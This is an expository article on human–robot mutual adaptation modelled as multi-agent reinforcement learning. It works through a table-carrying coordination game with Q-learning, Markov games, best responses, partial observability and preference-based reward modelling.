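# Human–robot mutual adaptation as multi-agent reinforcement learning

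## What is mutual adaptation, and what does reinforcement learning say about it?

In human–robot mutual adaptation, a person and a robot who share a task each change their behaviour in response to the other. Researchers study it in manufacturing, assistive care, search and rescue and household work. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error from numerical rewards, is one way to describe this process mathematically. The person and the robot are modelled as two learners in one environment, each affecting the other's experiences and rewards.

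*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives a much-used example. A person and a mobile robot with arms have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door (option A) or faces away from it (option B). Option A works better because the robot's forward sensor has a clear view of the doorway, but someone new to the task does not know about the sensor and may well prefer B. If the two push in different directions, the table does not move, so one of them has to give way.

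A robot that always gives way leaves the pair with the worse route, but one that never does forces the person to follow it to get the job done. Nikolaidis and colleagues warn that this may make the person lose trust in the robot and in time lead people to stop using it. The sensible course depends on how willing the person is to change, which the robot does not know when they first take hold of the table.

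### One side adapts, or both

A policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, that an agent uses to choose an action in each state of the task. In mutual adaptation, both partners change their policies in response to each other, whereas in one-way adaptation only one partner's policy changes. If both partners get better at lifting but neither reacts to what the other does, they have not mutually adapted.

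Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, sort their own systems by who adapts. In robot adaptation, the robot takes the person's preference as its goal and has to learn what that preference is. In human adaptation, the robot already has a model of how this person reacts to it, and uses the model to lead the person towards a better way of doing the task. In mutual adaptation, the robot has to act and observe to learn how this person changes, and it adjusts its own actions to what it learns.

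The table-carrying robot follows a single policy, computed in advance, whose inputs include the robot's running estimate of the person. Its behaviour changes during the task as this estimate changes, but the policy stays fixed. Other robots update the policy itself as they work. The two may look the same to the person, and researchers count both as adaptation.

Related terms are less settled. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024), a review of the field's vocabulary, notes that authors sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. The most careful attempt to separate them is in *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021), which distinguishes three terms by how long the change takes, whether it lasts, and whether anyone intends it.

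| | Co-adaptation | Co-learning | Co-evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timespan | Seconds to hours | Hours to weeks | Weeks to years |
| Does the change last? | Not necessarily, and probably not in a new context | Yes, and possibly in new contexts | Perhaps for a while; it may keep evolving |
| Intention | A consequence of interacting, with some drive to do better | Learning is an explicit goal | A consequence of interacting, possibly with an implicit drive to do better |

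On this account, co-learning includes co-adaptation. The partners first adjust to each other, often without noticing, and then communicate about what they have been doing, which makes them aware of the new habit and helps it last. Van Zoelen's 2025 dissertation, *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, keeps both parts but describes the second as updating a shared mental model, meaning a common picture of how the team works. For example, two partners who drift into carrying the table by way A have co-adapted, and if they then talk it over and carry a sofa the same way a week later, they have co-learned.

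Mutual adaptation, defined here as changes of policy, covers the first part of co-learning but not the talk. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation more broadly, to include changes in the partners' mental models as well as in their behavior. Under that definition, a person who privately concludes that the robot is unreliable but goes on acting as before has co-adapted, even though their policy has not changed.

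It is hard to say how much research has both sides adapting. Kumar and colleagues classed about 84% of the papers they assessed as describing two-way adaptation and about 6% as one-way, but they had searched for terms such as "mutual adaptation", so the high share is unsurprising. Van Zoelen points to a broad review of machine learning in human–robot collaboration in which every study seemed to assume that the person's strategy stays the same. That review is probably the better guide to ordinary practice in robot learning, where the assumption comes from the mathematics that most of the robots use.

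### The carrying game

A simpler version of the table task makes that mathematics easier to follow. In each round, the robot and the person choose A or B at the same time. Both receive the reward in the cell for their pair of choices, then face the same choice again with the next table.

| | Person chooses A | Person chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot chooses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot chooses B** | 0 | 6 |

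The numbers are illustrative rather than measured. They keep the ordering of the original task, in which the reward is positive at the two ways out and zero elsewhere.

The game is a coordination game, where partners do well by matching. In the textbook example, "battle of the sexes", the two players prefer different joint choices. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives them payoffs of 2 and 1 for one joint choice and 1 and 2 for the other. The carrying game has no such conflict of interest because both partners earn most from A, and a person who holds out for B does so out of habit or because they don't know about the sensor. Moving from B to A is still awkward because a partner who switches alone reduces both payoffs from 6 to 0. Unless the two happen to switch together, they earn nothing for at least one round.

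### One learner and its environment

Standard reinforcement learning has a single agent and treats everything else, including people, as part of the environment. At each step, the table-carrying robot observes the state, here the angle of the table, and uses its policy to choose an action, such as pushing clockwise. The environment then returns a reward and a new state, in which the table may or may not have turned a little. The robot uses this record (state, action, reward, next state) to adjust its policy or its estimates, then repeats the loop.

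The usual formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as a tuple of five parts:

(S, A, P, R, γ)

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

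The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of its rewards from now on with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy gives one interpretation of γ, in which the interaction has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step, so distant rewards may never arrive. In the carrying game, the return accounts for how long the pair disagree as well as for the rewards of 10 and 6. With γ = 0.9, a pair who always choose B together have a return of 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + …, or 60. If the robot instead insists on A, and the person resists for two rounds before choosing A from then on, the return is 0 + 0 + 8.1 + 7.29 + …, or 81. Insisting on A still gives a higher return than choosing B if the person resists for four rounds (about 66), but not if they resist for five (about 59). These figures assume that the person eventually switches to A.

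The value of a state under a policy is the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. Learning algorithms often work with a finer quantity, Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy these numbers satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

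The optimal value of an action, Q*, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. An agent that knows Q* needs no further planning and can simply take the action with the highest value.

### Q-learning, with numbers

A robot seldom knows P and R in advance. Q-learning is a method for estimating Q* without them. The agent keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action, and after every step it moves one entry part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

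Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate η controls how much the entry changes. The term in brackets is the error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate.

Suppose the robot plays the carrying game with a person who always chooses B, with η = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. There is only one state, so the entries are Q(A) and Q(B), and both start at 0. In the first round the robot chooses B and earns 6. The error is 6 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 6, so Q(B) rises to 3. In the second round it chooses B again. The error is 6 + 0.9 × 3 − 3 = 5.7, so Q(B) rises to 5.85. In the third round the robot tries A, the partners disagree, and the reward is 0. Q(A) still rises from 0 to about 2.6, because the update includes the discounted value of choosing B in the next round.

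With enough rounds, Q(B) approaches 60 and Q(A) approaches 54. The gap of 6 is the reward lost in one wasted round. The robot has learned to choose B, which is correct with this partner.

When the agent stores its estimates in a table, as here, they provably converge to Q* if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably over time. A common way to meet the first condition is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one occasionally.

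### Why a learning partner breaks the assumption

The proof also requires P and R to stay fixed. They may be random and unknown to the agent, but the probabilities must not change. People often violate this condition, though objects such as doors and tables satisfy it well enough.

If the person chooses A with probability p, the robot's expected reward in a round is 10p for choosing A and 6(1 − p) for choosing B. B is better at p = 0.2 (4.8 against 2), and A is better at p = 0.5 (5 against 3), so the robot's rewards and its best choice depend on the person's policy. In the full task, the transitions depend on it too, since the chance that the table turns when the robot pushes clockwise is the chance that the person also pushes clockwise. Murphy states the general result that the transitions one agent faces depend on the other agents' policies, so they change whenever those policies change,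 even if the physical world stays the same. This is called non-stationarity.

In the worked example, suppose that after many rounds the robot's entries are 60 for B and 54 for A, and the person, having heard about the sensor, switches to A. The robot chooses B and earns nothing, so Q(B) falls to 57. Two more failures bring it to 54.15 and then to about 51.4, and only then does A look better. Three wasted rounds are tolerable, but the convergence proof requires a learning rate that shrinks. If η has fallen to 0.001 by the time the person switches, the robot needs 106 failures in a row before it changes its choice, ignoring random tries. Few people would wait that long. A person who sees the robot stick to B will probably return to B, and the robot will never learn that the person was willing to choose A.

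The person may also be changing because of what the robot did. In the sum above, where insisting on A was worth 81, the first two rounds earned no reward and helped only by bringing the person round to A. A Q-learner with a single state cannot represent this, because the effect of insisting depends on how long the robot has already insisted, and the Markov restriction does not let the effect depend on history outside the state. Adding recent rounds to the state can satisfy the restriction, but the number of states grows quickly. With two choices for each partner, each round has 4 outcomes, so there are 64 histories of three rounds and more than a million of ten. The robot would have to visit each history many times, and the person would have to sit through every visit.

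Not knowing how a partner behaves is a different problem for a robot from having a partner whose behaviour changes. Van Zoelen and colleagues chose Q-learning for a simulated rescue robot partly because nobody can say beforehand what the person will do, which leaves the transitions unknown. Q-learning is designed to work without knowing the transitions, but its convergence guarantee fails if they change during learning.

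Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. A robot that keeps its learning rate high can follow a partner who changes slowly. People also seem to change in jumps. Van Zoelen found that pairs usually worked one way for a while and then suddenly switched to another. If that holds in general, a single-agent learner would do reasonably well during the steady periods and badly just after each switch. Van Zoelen also argues that a machine can adapt properly to its partner without any formal model of them. This conflicts with the planning approach of Nikolaidis and colleagues, and the dispute is unresolved.

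An engineer who accepts that the human partner learns has broadly two options. The first is to keep treating the person as part of the environment, a source of unexplained variation, and rely on the robot learning fast enough to keep up. The second is to model the person as an agent with their own actions, rewards and policy, which turns the Markov decision process into a Markov game.

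## How are a human and a robot written as two learners in one game?

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several agents. Each agent has its own actions and its own reward, and the next state depends on what all of them do. For one robot and one person, the game is a tuple of seven parts:

(S, Aᴿ, Aᴴ, T, Rᴿ, Rᴴ, γ)

S is again the set of states, and γ is the discount factor. Aᴿ and Aᴴ are the sets of actions available to the robot and the person. T(s′ | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the robot takes action aᴿ and the person takes action aᴴ. Rᴿ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) is the robot's reward for that step, and Rᴴ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) is the person's.

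At each step, both partners observe the state and choose their actions at the same time. The environment then moves to a new state and gives each partner a reward. In the table task, the table turns only if both partners try to turn it in the same direction, so the transition function T depends on both actions. The carrying game is a Markov game with a single state, so only the rewards matter. The robot's reward Rᴿ and the human's reward Rᴴ are the same payoff matrix, with values of 10, 6 and 0.

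The human and the robot can have the same reward or different ones. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses one shared reward for a human and an AI agent in a cooking game, which makes the game cooperative. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) gives the human and the AI agent separate rewards. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the game is zero-sum. The designer has to decide which fits. For example, a person and a robot carrying a table may share the goal of getting it through a door, but the person may also want to avoid straining their back, and a shared reward for reaching the door leaves that out.

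### From stochastic games to learning agents

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley defined these games in 1953 as "stochastic games". *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes them as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's version had two players with opposed interests and, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, some chance of ending at every step. That chance corresponds to 1 − γ in the discounted return. Shapley proved that such games have an equilibrium in policies that do not change over time, and Fink later extended the result to many players with any mix of rewards, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts.

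*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) brought Shapley's model, the Markov game, into reinforcement learning. Littman objected that a Markov decision process treats every other agent as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. A Markov decision process is a Markov game in which the second player has only one action. Littman at first took Markov games to be a generalisation of Markov decision processes, but reports in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* learning later that Shapley's model was four years older.

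The 1994 paper covers only zero-sum games, where a sensible agent prepares for the worst its opponent can do. Its method does not carry over to partners, who do not want the robot to fail. A robot that prepared for the worst in the carrying game would choose A with probability 0.375 and B otherwise. It would earn 3.75 a round on average whatever the person did (10 × 0.375 if the person chose A, 6 × 0.625 if they chose B). No other policy guarantees as much, but the pair could earn 10 a round if both chose A, or 6 if both chose B.

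A human's mistakes help the agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees, in which the agent wrongly assumes that the human will play perfectly. In the competitive game, it expects a reward of 3 and gets 7. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 and gets 1, so it may do worse than if it had aimed for a smaller reward.

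Littman acknowledged in 1994 that the zero-sum case leaves out cooperation, and in the retrospective he still doubted that games with arbitrary rewards can be "meaningfully solved". A shared reward removes part of the difficulty because some joint plan is best for both partners, but they still have to arrive at the same plan.

### What each partner faces alone

Suppose the person follows a fixed policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s), which gives the probability of each of their actions in each state. The robot can then average over what the person might do. For each of its own actions, this gives an effective transition function and an effective reward:

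T̄ᴿ(s′ | s, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᴿ, aᴴ)

R̄ᴿ(s, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s) · Rᴿ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ)

Both sums run over the person's actions, so aᴴ no longer appears on the left and the robot faces an ordinary Markov decision process. A proposition in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows that the optimal policy of that process is the robot's best response, meaning the policy that earns the most reward given how the person acts.

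In the full table task, if the person adopts way A and pushes clockwise with probability 0.9 instead of 0.3, the chance that the robot's clockwise push turns the table also rises from 0.3 to 0.9. This changes T̄ᴿ, although T stays the same.

In the carrying game, the robot's effective rewards are the averages given earlier, 10p for A and 6(1 − p) for B, where p is the probability that the person chooses A. These are equal at p = 0.375. The robot's best response is A above that value and B below it. Because A has the higher reward, the robot should choose it even when the person is somewhat more likely to choose B. A small change in the person's policy can also reverse the robot's best response when a much larger one does not. For example, the best response switches from B to A when p rises from 0.35 to 0.40, but stays at A when p rises from 0.40 to 1.

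The same calculation applies to the person. If the robot chooses A with probability q, the person earns an average of 10q from A and 6(1 − q) from B, so they should choose A only if q is above 0.375. A learning robot that has settled on B but still tries A in one round out of ten has q = 0.1, so the person earns an average of 1 from A and 5.4 from B. The robot's occasional experiments therefore give the person little reason to try A, even though both would gain if they switched together.

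If each partner's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing alone. In the carrying game, both always choosing A is one equilibrium and both always choosing B is another. In a third, each chooses A with probability 0.375 and earns only 3.75 on average. Biswas and colleagues use "convention" for any equilibrium a team could settle on. They call two conventions incompatible if one partner's half of the first does not work with the other partner's half of the second, as is the case with A and B. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), every discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, but it may have several. Even a perfect solution to the carrying game therefore does not show the robot which convention the person is following.

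This averaging assumes that the person's policy stays fixed. Littman tested how much a learner can gain against a fixed opponent. He trained players for a simplified game of soccer on a small grid, froze their policies, and trained a new challenger against each. The two players trained by ordinary Q-learning won no games against their challengers, while two trained for the worst case won 35% and 37.5% of theirs. The Q-learners had settled on deterministic policies, and in this game a challenger can find a perfect defence against any deterministic attack. In the carrying game, by contrast, a partner who always makes the same choice is the easiest to work with.

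People rarely stay fixed, but some kinds of change still fit a single-agent model. For example, a person might begin with B and then copy whatever the robot chose in the previous round. The person's behaviour changes but follows a fixed rule, so the robot can predict it by including its own last choice in the state. With γ = 0.9, always choosing A is then worth 90 (nothing in the first round and 10 in every round after it), against 60 for always choosing B. A robot that left its last choice out of the state and had always chosen B would have seen the person choose only B, and would conclude that p = 0.

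*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) gives the general result that if every other agent bases its choices on the last K steps, an agent needs to remember only those K steps to play a best response. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* adds two harder cases. If the robot cannot observe what the person remembers, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) and must estimate part of the state from what it sees. If the person's policy changes between episodes, the process is non-stationary and Q-learning loses its guarantee. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) likewise write in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that single-agent algorithms are enough if the other agents are not learning, but that the best response keeps changing if they are.

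### Three senses of shaping a partner's reward

When researchers write that one partner shapes the other's reward, they may mean a change in the partner's actions, in the other's beliefs, or in the reward function itself.

Shaping through actions is part of every Markov game, because each player's reward depends on both players' choices. If the robot raises q from 0.1 to 0.9, the person's average reward for choosing A rises from 1 to 9. The function Rᴴ does not change. The person earns more for choosing A because the robot does its part of A more often.

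A robot can also change what the person believes the payoffs to be. Suppose the person does not know about the sensor and thinks that carrying the table by way A is worth 4. They compare 4q with 6(1 − q) and choose A only if q is above 0.6. Once they learn that A is worth 10, their threshold falls to 0.375, although the true payoffs have not changed.

Nikolaidis and colleagues model the interaction as a repeated game in which the robot knows the true payoffs and the person may have them wrong. Each time the robot acts, the person learns the true payoffs of that action with some probability. In one of their experiments, a person and a robot cleared a table together, and the robot failed on purpose at the start so that the person would learn what it could do.

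When the robot always chooses A, a person may choose A whether or not they know its true value. If the robot becomes less reliable, with q = 0.5, a person who still thinks A is worth 4 goes back to B, while a person who knows it is worth 10 stays with A. A designer who wants a lasting change should therefore care which kind of shaping produced it.

Finally, one partner can give the other a signal that changes the reward function it learns from. In a method that Nikolaidis and colleagues call cross-training, the person and the robot first practise a task in their normal roles while the robot estimates the person's policy. They then swap roles, and the person demonstrates how they would like the robot's part done. The robot infers the person's reward function from the demonstrations and adopts it as its own. Suppose the demonstrations led the robot to value B at 10 and A at 6. It would now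 choose A only with a person whose p was above 0.625, up from 0.375. A reward model, a function fitted to people's judgements of behaviour, also changes a learner's reward in this way.

### Planning for a person the robot can only estimate

Nikolaidis and colleagues start from a general formulation of human–robot collaboration as a two-player game with partial information. The robot looks for the policy that maximises its expected total reward over the N steps of a task:

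πᴿ* ∈ argmax E[ Σ Rᴿ(xₜ, aᴿₜ, aᴴₜ) | πᴿ, πᴴ ]

Here xₜ is the state of the world at step t, and the sum runs from the first step to the last. If the robot controlled both partners, it would choose A for both. But the robot can only estimate the person's policy from what they do, so it takes the expectation over the policies the person might have.

Nikolaidis and colleagues give four reasons why solving the game is hard. The robot may not know the person's reward. If it does, it may still fail to predict what the person will do, because people have limited time and attention and do not always choose what is best for them. Even with perfectly rational people, an exhaustive search for the equilibria takes too long in most cases. And even if the rewards are identical, most real problems have several equilibria, and the robot has no way to know which one the person will choose. They therefore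 make assumptions about how people behave instead of solving the game for both sides. Different assumptions produce the three kinds of adaptation.

| | Robot adaptation | Human adaptation | Mutual adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward the robot maximises** | The person's (Rᴿ ≡ Rᴴ) | Its own | Its own |
| **What the person's policy depends on** | The state of the world | The state and the robot's past actions | The state and the robot's past actions |
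| **What the robot has to find out** | What the person wants and does | Nothing about how this person reacts, which it already knows | How this person reacts |

Robot adaptation suits work such as assembly, where the tolerances are fixed but many details are up to the mechanic. Learning each mechanic's preferences from scratch takes many rounds of training. But in pilot studies, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that people followed only a few dominant strategies, even when a task allowed very many action sequences. The researchers grouped recorded demonstrations into types and learned a reward and a policy for each, so the robot only has to identify a new worker's type.

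The robot updates its belief after each action. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of update for a person's goal. Suppose someone heading for A pushes clockwise 90% of the time, someone heading for B does so 20% of the time, and the robot starts by considering both goals equally likely. One clockwise push raises its belief in A from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

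Ghose and colleagues' robot also tries to create situations in which different goals call for different actions. A person making pancakes and a person making muffins both start by mixing batter, so the robot learns little about the goal from watching them mix. It tries to reach a step where the two recipes differ. The planner assumes that the person's goal stays the same. The robot influences what the person does next, but the person does not adapt to it in the sense used in the table's second column.

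The person still plays an active part when the two share a reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies assistance games, in which the robot serves an objective that the person knows and the robot does not. Both sides know the robot's initial belief about the objective, so the person can work out what the robot believes after each move. The person's best strategy then depends on that belief as well as on the state. For example, someone carrying furniture with a robot might push harder than necessary to make their intention clear. The first column of the table, in which the person responds only to the state of the world, therefore simplifies even robot adaptation.

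In human adaptation, the person's policy depends on the history of the robot's actions. Nikolaidis and colleagues compare this to an underactuated system, which has parts that no motor drives directly. The robot controls only its own arms, but it can plan for how its actions now will affect what the person does later. A full history grows without limit, so the researchers keep the problem manageable by assuming, for example, that people remember only recent steps or respond as well as they can to the robot's last action.

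They also write that the robot's reward now differs from the person's, Rᴿ ≠ Rᴴ. This needs careful reading, because both partners in their repeated game receive the same reward at every step, and Rᴴ is only what the person believes the payoffs to be. A robot that maximises Rᴿ in this game is correcting a mistake. If the person really did prefer B, a robot following the same mathematics would lead them away from what they want.

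In mutual adaptation, the robot does not know how a particular person reacts. Nikolaidis and colleagues represent the person's way of reacting as a hidden variable that the robot estimates during the interaction. In the carrying game, suppose the person either always chooses B or is the copier described earlier, who begins with B and then repeats the robot's last choice. The robot gives the copier a probability of 0.3. It could choose A twice and then match the person's second-round choice.

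With 20 rounds to play and no discounting, the robot earns 190 from this plan with the copier and 108 with the other person, an average of about 133. Always choosing B earns it 120. With only 5 rounds, it earns 40 or 18 from the plan, an average of about 25, and 30 from always choosing B. The robot earns less in the two rounds of A than it would by choosing B, but it learns what kind of person it is working with and leads the copier towards A. It needs no separate instruction to explore or to teach, since both follow from maximising expected reward when enough rounds remain.

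In this formulation only the robot optimises. The person's learning is a rule inside πᴴ, whose form the robot's designer chooses. Other researchers make both sides learn, usually with a stand-in for the person. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026), the surgeon and the robot each apply a force to the same instrument, and the forces add up. During training, either a second learned policy or a fixed controller supplies the human's force, so only some runs have two learners. During evaluation, a real operator takes over and the robot's policy is frozen, so only the operator can adapt.

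### When the partners see different things

In a Markov game, both partners can normally see the whole state. But when a person and a robot carry a table through a door, a robot whose sensor faces the doorway sees things that the person at the other end cannot. A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) covers such cases. Each agent must act on its own observation alone, without seeing the full state, and all agents share one reward. *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) classes the Dec-POMDP as the special case of a partially observable Markov game with a shared reward function.

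Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human-Robot Collaboration via Heterogeneous-Agent Lyapunov Policy Optimization*, use this model for tasks such as carrying an object through a narrow passage. In training, a simulated humanoid that can learn replaces the person, and each partner has a separate policy that depends only on its own observations. The humanoid learns because robots trained with a scripted partner tend to fail when a partner departs from the script. But this brings back the moving target problem, since both policies change during training and the usual method updates each one as if the other were fixed.

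Partial observation can lower a pair's reward even if both partners want the same thing. Suppose that in half the rounds of the carrying game something blocks way A, so that choosing A together earns 0 instead of 10, while B still earns 6. If both partners can see the obstacle, they choose A when the way is clear and B when it is blocked, and earn 8 on average. If only the robot can see it and the two cannot communicate, the person has to make the same choice in both situations, and the best the pair can do is always choose B, for 6. They could average 8 again if the robot used an action to tell the person what it sees, perhaps by tilting the table before they set off.

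The hidden fact in this example is about the world, but in mutual adaptation it is about the person, and both partners may be able to see the table and the door. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise uses a fully observable Markov game in which only the person knows their goal. A Dec-POMDP can represent this if the designer makes the goal part of the state that only the person observes and lets the shared reward depend on it. It cannot represent a robot and a person with different goals, because it has only one reward.

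A robot that knows a person's goal still does not know how that person will respond to the robot. Biswas and colleagues use an interactive POMDP, whose state includes both the physical world and a model of the partner. The model covers the convention the person is following and the rule they use to adapt to the robot. That rule depends on what the person believes about the robot, which could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Biswas and colleagues stop at two levels, where the robot reasons about a person who reasons about a simple robot. Even then, they consider an exact solution intractable, so they approximate it by training the robot with partners that adapt.

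## How does this differ from learning a reward from human feedback?

A person can also shape a robot's behaviour without taking part in the task. They can watch the robot work and say which behaviour they prefer, and a learning algorithm can turn those judgements into a reward. Researchers use "human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning" both for this arrangement and for tasks in which the person acts alongside the robot, but the person has a different mathematical role in each.

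### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model predicts how a person would rate a behaviour, and its predictions serve as the reward in training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out a version that later work still follows. The agent's policy and the reward model are both neural networks, and three processes update them side by side:

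1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person marks which clip is better, or that the two are equally good, or that they cannot compare them.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices collected so far.

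The step from choices to numbers uses the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(r̂₁) / (exp(r̂₁) + exp(r̂₂))

Here r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. Christiano and colleagues compare them to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

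Suppose two clips show a pair carrying a table, one using way A and the other way B, and the model gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers B is e² / (e¹ + e²), or about 0.73. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picks B and 1.31 if they pick A. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the total loss. For a person who picks B in 80 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting reward for B is ln(80/20), or about 1.39, higher than the reward for A. Only this difference matters, because adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the predictions.

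The formula treats the 20 choices of A as noise. According to *B-Pref* (2021), a set of benchmarks for this kind of learning, Bradley–Terry assumes that teachers choose at random in one particular way, and the inference may be poor if real teachers err differently. Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula by assuming that people answer completely at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Under that assumption, the same 80 choices out of 100 imply a larger gap of about 1.61.

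The method needs little of the person's time. With about 700 comparisons, agents in simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task nobody had written a reward for. Results on Atari video games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In all these tasks, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest.

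### Before and after 2017

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced an earlier method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which fits a person's ratings directly. A trainer watches the agent, pressing one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict this response for each state and action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future approval, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered each action's long-term effects. In fast tasks, the algorithm spreads the credit or blame from each key press over the actions of the last fraction of a second, to allow for human reaction time.

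Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the best of the other methods in the comparison cleared 5. Some of those methods reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

Work from 2025 still uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood, though some of it changes the task or the kind of model being trained. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) still presents preference-based learning with the 2017 formula and loss. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) fits a reward network to choices between clips so that an agent exploring many skills favours those that people like. For language models, the person compares two written responses to a prompt instead of two clips. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) trains a model that writes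 out its reasoning about each response before judging it. Human preference data contain no such reasoning, so the training averages over the reasoning the model might produce while still maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

### The person's part in the mathematics

In reward modelling, the person gives feedback but takes no action in the task, and the algorithm treats that feedback as a fixed function of behaviour. Mutual adaptation is instead modelled as a game in which the person acts, earns rewards and learns.

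| | Reward modelling | Game with a learning person |
|---|---|---|
| **What the person does** | Judges behaviour | Chooses actions that affect the task |
| **What the robot estimates** | What the person likes | How the person acts, and how that changes |
| **Source of the robot's reward** | The fitted model | The payoffs of the task |
| **How a change in the person appears** | As noise or error in the fit | As something the robot's actions can cause |

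In a Markov decision process (S, A, P, R, γ), a reward model replaces R and leaves the transition probabilities P unchanged. This is enough for a robot that works alone, because the physics of a backflip stay the same however well the robot performs it. When a robot carries a table with a partner, the partner's choices also affect where the table goes, and a reward model does not predict those choices. The robot may therefore need a model of its partner as well as a reward model.

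Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, built a task in which a person and a robot tilt a tray to roll a ball into a hole. Each controls one axis, so neither can succeed alone. The robot loses 1 point at every time step and gains 10 when the ball reaches the hole. The person gives no ratings and affects the robot's learning only through how they tilt the tray. Shafti and colleagues describe this setup as a special case of a multi-agent system and contrast it with TAMER, where the person communicates with the agent explicitly.

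### The carrying game, worked both ways

Suppose a designer fits a reward model before the person has heard about the sensor. The person prefers B to A in 80 of 100 comparisons and ranks both above any clip in which the table doesn't move. The model gives B the highest reward, so the robot learns to choose B. The person also chooses B, and the pair earn 6 a round, or 120 over 20 rounds. More comparisons from the same person would make the estimate more precise without changing the robot's choice. The pair never carry a table by way A, so the person doesn't learn from the work that A is better.

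*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) gives the full version of the repeated game described earlier, in which the person learns the true payoffs of the robot's action with probability α. In a simple variant based on the carrying game, the person chooses B until they learn about the sensor and A from then on, and they have a 0.5 chance of learning each time the robot chooses A. A robot that always chooses A loses two rounds on average to disagreement and earns about 180 over 20 rounds, compared with 120 for always choosing B. If the chance of learning is only 0.1, the robot loses nearly nine rounds and earns about 112, which is less than it would earn by always choosing B.

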